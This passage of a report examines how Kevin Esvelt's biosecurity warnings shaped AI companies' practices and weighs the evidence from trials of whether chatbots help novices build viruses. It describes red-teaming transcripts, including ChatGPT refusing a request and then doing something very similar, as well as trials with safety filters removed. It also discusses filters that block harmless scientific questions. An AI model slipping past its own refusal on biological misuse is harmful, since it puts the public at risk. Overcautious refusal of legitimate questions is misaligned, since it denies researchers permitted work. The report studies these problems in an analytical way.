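Companies have followed Esvelt's advice least on open weights. In his slides, he argues that if future models can give world-leading scientific advice, publishing their weights creates "major security vulnerabilities without any foreseeable solutions". He says companies have often patched models on their own servers after testers found a problem, which they cannot do once the weights are public.

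Anthropic took a similar view in its 2023 policy, writing that an ASL-3 model might have difficulty passing the required safety tests, or be unable to pass them, if the company released the model's weights. The policy predates the hackathon paper, so Anthropic did not get this view from the paper.

Other developers test their open-weight models before publishing them. Before releasing Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta ran a trial of whether the model helped people plan chemical or biological attacks, and found no significant effect. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by training a copy to be as capable as possible in biology, and concluded that even this copy did not reach its "high" threshold. Esvelt and colleagues had recommended a test of this kind to NIST in February 2024, and OpenAI asked SecureBio, among others, to review its method. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights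 of its R1 model in January 2025 with a technical report that included no tests for biological misuse.

### Consulting and the 2026 transcripts

The most specific change anyone has linked to Esvelt personally is small. He told the New York Times that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to make it refuse to discuss a particular microbe that threatens agriculture. When reporters asked Claude about the microbe, it refused. They also found that the restriction did not cover everything Anthropic offered. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at the company, said this was intentional.

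Esvelt considers this kind of warning necessary. "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix," he told the newspaper. In 2026 he shared chatbot conversations with it to add public pressure. The conversations were with products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and covered ways of spreading biological material, livestock diseases, and a new toxin. In one, ChatGPT declined a request because the answer would be too easy to misuse, then did something very similar.

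All three companies, each judging its own product, replied that the conversations didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said that its own biologists had found the information public and harmless, and that the conversations came from an earlier model. Sanderford distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act on it.

Outside experts did not settle the dispute. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the chatbots' suggestions "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a biological weapons specialist, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all, but he too worried about experienced people using AI. These experts were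 more concerned about trained people than about the novices in Esvelt's 2023 paper.

### Who should have access

Esvelt told the New York Times that companies should censor a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. Anthropic's 2023 policy allows the company to give a small group of vetted researchers access to dangerous capabilities they need for work such as cancer research. Here too, Anthropic published the idea first, five months before Esvelt and colleagues suggested identity checks to NIST.

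The disagreement is about how much to restrict. The policy treats vetted access as an exception for "limited cases", whereas Esvelt would require approval for much more of biology. Anthropic already blocks some harmless questions, which Sanderford said it accepts "out of an abundance of caution". Requiring approval would spare legitimate researchers some of those refusals, but everyone else would lose access to more information, and someone would have to decide who qualifies. Sceptics told the newspaper that tighter limits could hold back medical advances such as new drugs.

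### How strong is each link?

Few of the links between Esvelt and company practice are both direct and confirmed by the company concerned.

| Company practice | Connection to Esvelt | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's filter on one agricultural threat | He has consulted for Anthropic and says it made the change | Direct contact, on his account |
| Training-data filtering | He says many developers have his list; SecureBio says its own lists shaped several models | Direct contact, mostly through SecureBio |
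| OpenAI's 2024 controlled trial | OpenAI cites both of his 2023 papers | Citation |
| Biological tests in companies' safety reports | Companies cite SecureBio, which he co-founded and others run | Citation of SecureBio, not of him |
| Testing open-weight models with safeguards removed | He recommended it to NIST; SecureBio reviewed OpenAI's method | Resemblance, with direct contact through SecureBio |
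| Thresholds based on help to non-experts | His classroom paper had the same concern, but OpenAI had raised it earlier | Resemblance only |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's first biological testing | Both began before his paper and relied on other known experts | None documented |

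## Did the evidence justify the attention?

Esvelt's 2023 studies reached senators, journalists and AI companies before anyone had published a controlled trial of whether chatbots help people plan or make a biological weapon. Three questions bear on whether the studies deserved that attention: did they show that the chatbots of the time raised the risk, did later evidence support their warning, and did precautions make sense without proof?

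### What critics found in the 2023 studies

In November 2023 a pseudonymous critic posted a long review of the evidence for a claim in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The claim was that some future AI models would be too dangerous to release with open weights, partly because they might help people make biological weapons. The critic followed each citation about biological weapons to its source. Some led to statements in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave conclusions without the data, and others to speculation about what LLMs might do. The only experiment was the classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, which was also cited in other policy papers.

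The critic argued that a chatbot adds to the danger only if it supplies something people cannot easily get elsewhere, and only if the lack of that information is what stops them. The classroom exercise had no group that used the web alone, so it could not show that the first condition was met. The critic made the same objection to the hackathon paper. That paper had also been revised to say that training the model on virology papers made no difference, without reporting an experiment that showed this.

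One of the hackathon paper's authors, writing in a personal capacity, conceded that without a web-search control, the paper did not show that current open-weight models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The team had considered such a control and decided against it. But the author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a chatbot matters because it acts as a cheap expert tutor, and that anyone who expects such tutors to speed up drug research should expect them to help attackers too.

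The critic replied that an attacker could learn the same laboratory skills by asking a chatbot innocent-sounding questions, even with its safeguards intact. If that is right, restricting open-weight models would achieve less than Esvelt hoped, and checking DNA orders would matter more.

Other readers pointed out that the policy paper did not call for a ban on existing models, and that a footnote said the paper did not claim those models were already too risky. The critic replied that the paper recommended action soon even though the dangers it described came from models that might be far in the future.

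The critic also questioned the work's funding. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker linked to the effective altruism movement, had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the classroom paper's authors worked, and at least $5 million to GovAI. The critic suggested that Open Philanthropy had either failed to notice that the experiments could not answer the question, or wanted research to cite in support of a policy it already favoured. One reader replied that it had also funded research arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk. The grants show that one funder supported both the experiments and the policy work that cited them, but not that it influenced the findings, and the missing control group is an equally serious flaw whoever paid.

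A year later, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published research and concluded that it did not support the popular concern about current models. They stressed that an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. To show how few people have these, they cited Esvelt's own estimate of about 30,000. Several members of the team worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop LLMs and would have to comply with any new rules, so the sceptics had interests at stake too. The team did not rule out a danger from future models and asked for better ways to test for it.

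### The first controlled trials

In January 2024, OpenAI and RAND each published a trial that included a group with only internet access. In OpenAI's trial, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students attempted five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Some participants also had GPT-4, and the biologists among them used a version without safeguards. The GPT-4 users did not score significantly higher, but Esvelt pointed out in his 2025 slides that the trial did not show that the two groups performed equally well either.

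RAND gave teams of three people up to 80 hours over seven weeks to plan an attack in one of four scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two LLMs. Eight specialists graded the plans and found no significant difference between teams with and without an LLM. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, gives a p-value of 0.64 for 15 teams. If LLMs had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time. With so few teams, only a large effect would have been detectable.

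These trials measured answers and plans and involved no laboratory work. They were still the best evidence available, and they gave no sign that the chatbots of 2023 raised the risk much. Esvelt later came close to agreeing when he conceded that uplift in early 2024 was "arguably" small.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large test of novices in a real laboratory, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off.

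Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Of the 77 people with LLMs, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

So few people finished that the result is very uncertain. The completion rates, 5.2% with LLMs and 6.6% without, give a ratio of 0.79, which on its own would suggest that LLMs slightly hindered people. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without LLMs is 6.6%, the data fit a rate with LLMs anywhere from below 2% to about 17%.

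Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the much lower rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Tripling them would raise it to about 17%, and a trial like this would still miss that about one time in four.

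The researchers later combined the results from all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a doubling.

Some results also suggested that LLMs helped modestly. People with LLMs were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of people without LLMs, a difference just short of statistical significance.

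The result surprised most specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts. The median prediction was 12% success without LLMs and 27% with them. The virologists' predictions were furthest from the result, at 30% and 40%. So by 2025 many experts believed chatbots helped novices more than the trial found. After the respondents learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

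### Why high test scores did not mean success in the laboratory

Novices gained much more from LLMs on computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Average accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with LLMs. The researchers call this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its original level. On the VCT, SecureBio's virology test, novices with LLMs scored 28%, above the expert virologists' average of 22%.

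Seven of the 19 authors worked at SecureBio, which also built some of the tests, so readers have reason to want an independent replication. Only ten people answered the multiple-choice and written questions, which made up most of the test sets.

LLMs gave no advantage in one exercise, a long virology problem for which every participant received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a search for information into a reading task, though an error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result. If they are right, much of the benefit in the other exercises came from finding the right source.

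High test scores are compatible with weak laboratory results. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and whether to believe the answer. In Zhang's study, the models alone often beat the novices using them. In the laboratory, people also have to handle equipment and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Active Site's participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, and 40% of those with LLMs never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine.

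Bad advice from the models also contributed to the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND) reviewed the chat logs and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA-assembly task, only 29 of the 60 LLM users who got as far as requesting materials had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The models had often recommended the wrong materials or method. A lack of manual skill therefore explains less of the failure than it first seemed to, although the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable.

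The laboratory evidence supports both of Esvelt's explanations for the limited uplift: model errors and unskilled users. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these errors. If the errors are disappearing, a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

Nobody has yet published such a repeat. Both trials used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. The trial found no significant difference between Reflection's new model and another AI model, Kimi K3, but it did not compare the new model with web search. The company's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

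Esvelt's forecast of substantial uplift within one to three years covers May 2026 to May 2028. The mid-2025 models already gave novices substantial uplift on computer tasks, but the forecast remains untested for laboratory work.

### Was precaution reasonable without proof?

Specialists disagreed about how long to wait for evidence. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* reported an exchange in August 2024 about AI models trained on biological data. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University wanted researchers to understand what such models could do before governments regulated them. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted governments to listen to developers about what the next generation of models might do.

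The case for acting early rests mainly on how many people a pandemic could kill. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimated how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try, how often the authorities would stop them, and how often a release would start an epidemic. He then supposed that AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers with planning. Under these assumptions, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

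These figures are largely judgement. Righetti's range for the higher estimate is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end is no higher than his central estimate without AI. He was also a senior author of the Active Site trial, and he thanks Esvelt among several dozen people who discussed the report with him. Still, the calculation shows why a small trial that finds no uplift is not very reassuring. An extra ten percentage points is about the improvement that Active Site's trial had a one-in-four chance of missing, although its tasks were simpler than making influenza.

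One of the Active Site trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), argued that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because reliable filters take months to build. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which developers kept releasing new models.

Esvelt noted that convincing a developer not to release a model would almost certainly mean disclosing a way to cause catastrophic harm. That is a fair reason to keep some evidence private, but it also means outsiders can't check it. The critic of the 2023 studies argued that anyone who uses secret evidence to argue for laws should be especially careful with the reasoning they do publish. The claims in the 2023 abstracts were too confident to meet that standard.

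Filters adopted as a precaution block some legitimate scientific questions, and METR's author expects this to matter more as AI becomes more useful in research. The filters may also fail to stop misuse, since about 90% of the people using LLMs in Zhang's study gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them.

Developers of open-weight models could lose more. The critic thought the liability and insurance scheme that Gopal and colleagues proposed would amount to a ban, and argued that hardly any open-source software would exist if governments had required catastrophe insurance for it in 1995.

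Attention to AI can also crowd out other defences. David Manheim told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risks has "nothing to do with AI". Steph Batalis of Georgetown University agreed that filling basic gaps in biological defence would do the most good for the money. Meanwhile, the US government had laid off nearly a quarter of its health department's staff. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for giving at least as much attention to how AI could improve biosecurity as to its risks. This complaint does not obviously apply to Esvelt, since most of his programme predates his work on chatbots.

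Precaution was therefore more reasonable for some measures than for others. Testing new models before release made sense in 2023 because the danger was plausible and nobody had measured it. DNA screening made sense whether or not chatbots helped attackers. The studies gave much weaker support for restricting open-weight models, and restrictions could place a heavy burden on researchers and smaller developers. The best argument for restrictions is still that nobody can recall published weights if a later trial finds a problem.

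### The dispute in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of worrying requests to Claude. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the users hid which countries they were in while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Gounder (2026), a physician, describes them in *Anthropic report* as scientists whose research could have supported the development of biological weapons. She points out that Anthropic blocked the conversations voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails against such use.

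The cases added to calls to slow AI development. They are evidence that people with scientific training seek this kind of help, something the trials could not show. But a request does not show how much Claude would have added to what a trained scientist could already do, or whether the person meant harm.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI could help design a virus worse than any in nature, the possibility behind Esvelt's October 2026 essay on pathogens that evade vaccines. Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that recent experiments that used AI to produce new viruses are a reason to build several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates a weapon. But experts who spoke to Transformer early in 2026 doubted that even the best virologists could use the models of the time to create a lethal, highly contagious pathogen to order. In September, *AIが生物兵器を生む日*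 (2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reported that many scientists think existing measures are enough.

SecureBio's *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience, a common source of reassurance, is a weak defence. Active Site's results partly support this argument. More than half of the novices without LLMs learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult, but very few completed the whole sequence of tasks.

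Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about trained people than about novices, and there is the least evidence about trained people. METR's author says trials of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons will be substantially harder to run than Active Site's, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define. He wants researchers to start piloting them now.
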